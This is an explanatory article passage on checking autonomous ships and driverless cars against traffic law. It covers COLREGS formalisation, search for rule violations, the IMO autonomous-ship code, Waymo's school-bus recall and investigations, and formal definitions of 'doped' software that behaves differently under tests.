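These results hold for two power-driven ships on the open sea, with no obstacles or special traffic lanes. The software also receives the other ship's exact position and speed, which no real radar provides. *Staying on Spec* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a method for monitoring compliance with formalised COLREGS under uncertainty. The method uses recorded data to estimate where the other ship could go.

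When three ships meet, one may have to keep its course for the second and turn to avoid the third. Better sensors would not resolve this conflict, and Krasowski and Althoff point out that the treaty on preventing collisions at sea doesn't either. They consider this a task for regulators, because no formal check is possible until someone decides what the ship should do.

The treaty also expects a ship to act if the other fails to give way, but it doesn't define how to minimise the risk of a collision. The researchers designed three emergency manoeuvres that they considered sensible but could not verify against the law. Their filtered controller spent about 6% of its time in this emergency mode, so the zero in the table applies only to the ordinary rules.

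"Good seamanship" is missing altogether. The COLREGS require sailors to take the precautions that ordinary practice or special circumstances call for, which may include departing from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. This is an open standard, like "safe distance" on the road. An engineer can encode examples of it, but the duty also covers situations that any finite list would leave out.

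### Searching for violations

Random tests at sea rarely produce a difficult encounter. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, used an optimiser to search for ways of steering the other ship that make the learned controller break a COLREGS rule.

The controller can't break the rule if the ships don't meet, so the optimiser first steers them towards an encounter. It then reduces the controller's margin of compliance until the margin is negative. The other ship has to obey its own rules throughout, so that any violation is the controller's fault. The researchers add the scenarios that produce violations to the controller's training and repeat the search.

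Müller and colleagues found that using an optimiser to search for violations produced more consistent compliance. The search is a useful complement to a filter because it exposes weaknesses that ordinary traffic might not reveal for years. A search that finds no violation proves very little, though, since one may exist in a scenario the optimiser never tried.

### A voluntary code for autonomous ships

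In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes the code as goal-based, which means it sets the required result and leaves much of the method to designers. The ships must be as safe as conventional ones.

The IMO's code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July for large cargo ships on international routes and will remain voluntary for at least two years, according to Sea and Job's *IMO adopts first global code for autonomous ships*. Friedman (2026) noted in June that the final text was not yet public, in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*.

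The IMO's safety code for autonomous ships relies heavily on people. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) reports that the master keeps overall responsibility even when ashore. Crew members must also be able to check and override the system's decisions, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026). If there is time to understand the situation, a master can supply the judgement about good seamanship that the formulas lack.

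### From sea to road

Road traffic has more participants and more rules. Manas and colleagues describe projects that have translated German motorway rules and right-of-way rules at junctions into temporal logic. Encoding a whole traffic code takes so much work that researchers often start with a small part of it. In 2021 the US Federal Highway Administration began developing a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles.

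One of the survey's examples is an experimental planner that looks up the relevant law as the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights. A language model reads the law and advises the car to stop. Both this planner and a hand-written formula work only if the car first recognises the bus and its other software acts on the result.

### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 22 September 2025, one of its cars in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency thought it very likely that similar incidents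 had already happened, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted on 10 December. The software already made cars stop for school buses and kept them from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. A version released on 20 August changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

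By this account, the software contained the rule, but a wrong prediction triggered a competing rule that overrode it. A car that stopped and then moved off could satisfy the short school-bus formula while violating the full one. A filter enforcing the full formula might well have prevented such incidents, because the cars had already recognised the bus and begun to yield.

Waymo found the fault by monitoring its cars. The first known case dates from 22 September, engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the update. By December, the recall of 3,067 driving systems was largely a formality because they already had the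 new software.

NHTSA's recall file lists 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions, but the fault was still dangerous. In Austin, Texas, one car passed a school bus "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", according to a school district letter that Michigan Public (2025) quotes.

### Violations after the software change

By the time of the recall, the Austin school district had counted 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five were in November, after Waymo had told the district about software updates. Some of those cars may still have been running the old version, since the rollout lasted until 17 November. By early January the district's count was 20, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass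 Stopped School Buses* (2026).

An incident on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the rollout ended, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

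Here the car appears to have applied the right rule to wrong information from a human assistant. A filter that accepted the assistant's answer would also have let the car go. A safer design might keep the car stopped while its own cameras still detected a possible stop arm, though some cars would then wait behind buses that had finished loading. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause and is also investigating similar incidents in Austin, including one two days later.

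In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a new inquiry into whether the software change was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the update. NHTSA's total count of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Public reports mention 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but the Austin figure appears to date from 2025 and omits the later cases.

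The update did not end the violations, but it is harder to judge whether it made them rarer. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year after the update. Even if incidents had become much less frequent, most of them could still have happened after the update. To compare the two versions, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met under each.

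NHTSA has not yet found the remedy inadequate or established what caused the later incidents. Possible causes include the old conflict between rules, faulty perception and more wrong answers from remote assistants. The evidence so far does not suggest that the software omitted the duty to stop.

### What Waymo's safety record measures

St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says its cars have had no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging if true, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to record the violation and pursue it. The January findings drew on video evidence, and the bus had cameras that film passing vehicles. A district without such cameras would probably detect fewer violations.

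Waymo has also said that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The company believed that the November update made its cars better than people at stopping for school buses, but human drivers are a low standard for comparison. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

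Comparing driverless cars with human drivers can help show whether they make roads safer overall, but not whether they obey the law, which requires every vehicle to stop. A fleet can have few crashes and still break a particular rule repeatedly, especially if the rule exists for rare events, such as a child running out from behind a bus.

Austin's school district had made a simpler request, that Waymo stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. In a message in November 2025, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so. Software could enforce this rule with only a clock and perhaps a map, without recognising buses. Compliance would be much easier to verify than compliance with the duty to stop, but the rule would also remove a lawful service from the streets for several hours a day.

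### Clean software

The school-bus violations were discovered because they happened in public. But regulators test many products under fixed conditions, and a pass means little if the software behaves differently outside the test. The owner of a device usually can't check this because, as *Facets of Software Doping* (D'Argenio, Finkbeiner and Hermanns, 2018) points out, owners typically have a licence to use the software but no control over it.

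*Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) proposed formal definitions of "clean" software, prompted by the diesel emissions scandal. The basic idea is that a program must behave similarly in the test conditions and near them. Software that fails such a definition is called "doped".

To apply this, someone has to define a distance between two inputs and a distance between two outputs. Let i be a test input, i′ another input, and S(i) the program's output. The program is robustly clean if, for every such pair:

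distance(i, i′) ≤ a → distance(S(i), S(i′)) ≤ b

The tolerances a and b are part of an agreement about what counts as similar. Suppose an inspector tests a dam's software at an inflow of 100 and sees a release of 30. The agreed tolerances are 5 for inflow and 3 for release. If the software releases only 10 at an inflow of 97, it is doped, because the inflow differs by 3, which is within tolerance, but the release differs by 20, which is well outside it.

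If the release drops at an inflow of 90 instead, this definition doesn't apply, because the inflow is too far from the test. A stricter version, which *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) calls func-cleanness, ties the permitted difference in output to the difference in input. If the release may change by at most half as much as the inflow, it can fall by 5 at an inflow of 90, so a fall of 20 would count as doping.

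Ordinary temporal logic can't express either definition, because its formulas describe one run of a program at a time. D'Argenio and colleagues use an extension called HyperLTL, whose formulas can relate several runs to each other. For simpler programs they use self-composition, which joins two copies of the program into one so that existing verification tools can compare their outputs.

An inspector can check for doping without a complete formal version of the law, which is useful where nobody has managed to write one. But a dam that releases nothing under any conditions would pass this check, so the test itself still has to establish that the behaviour is lawful. The check can also flag software that obeys the law. If the law lowers the minimum release once inflow drops below 98, complying produces the same sudden change as cheating, so whoever sets the tolerances has to know the law well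 enough to allow for that.
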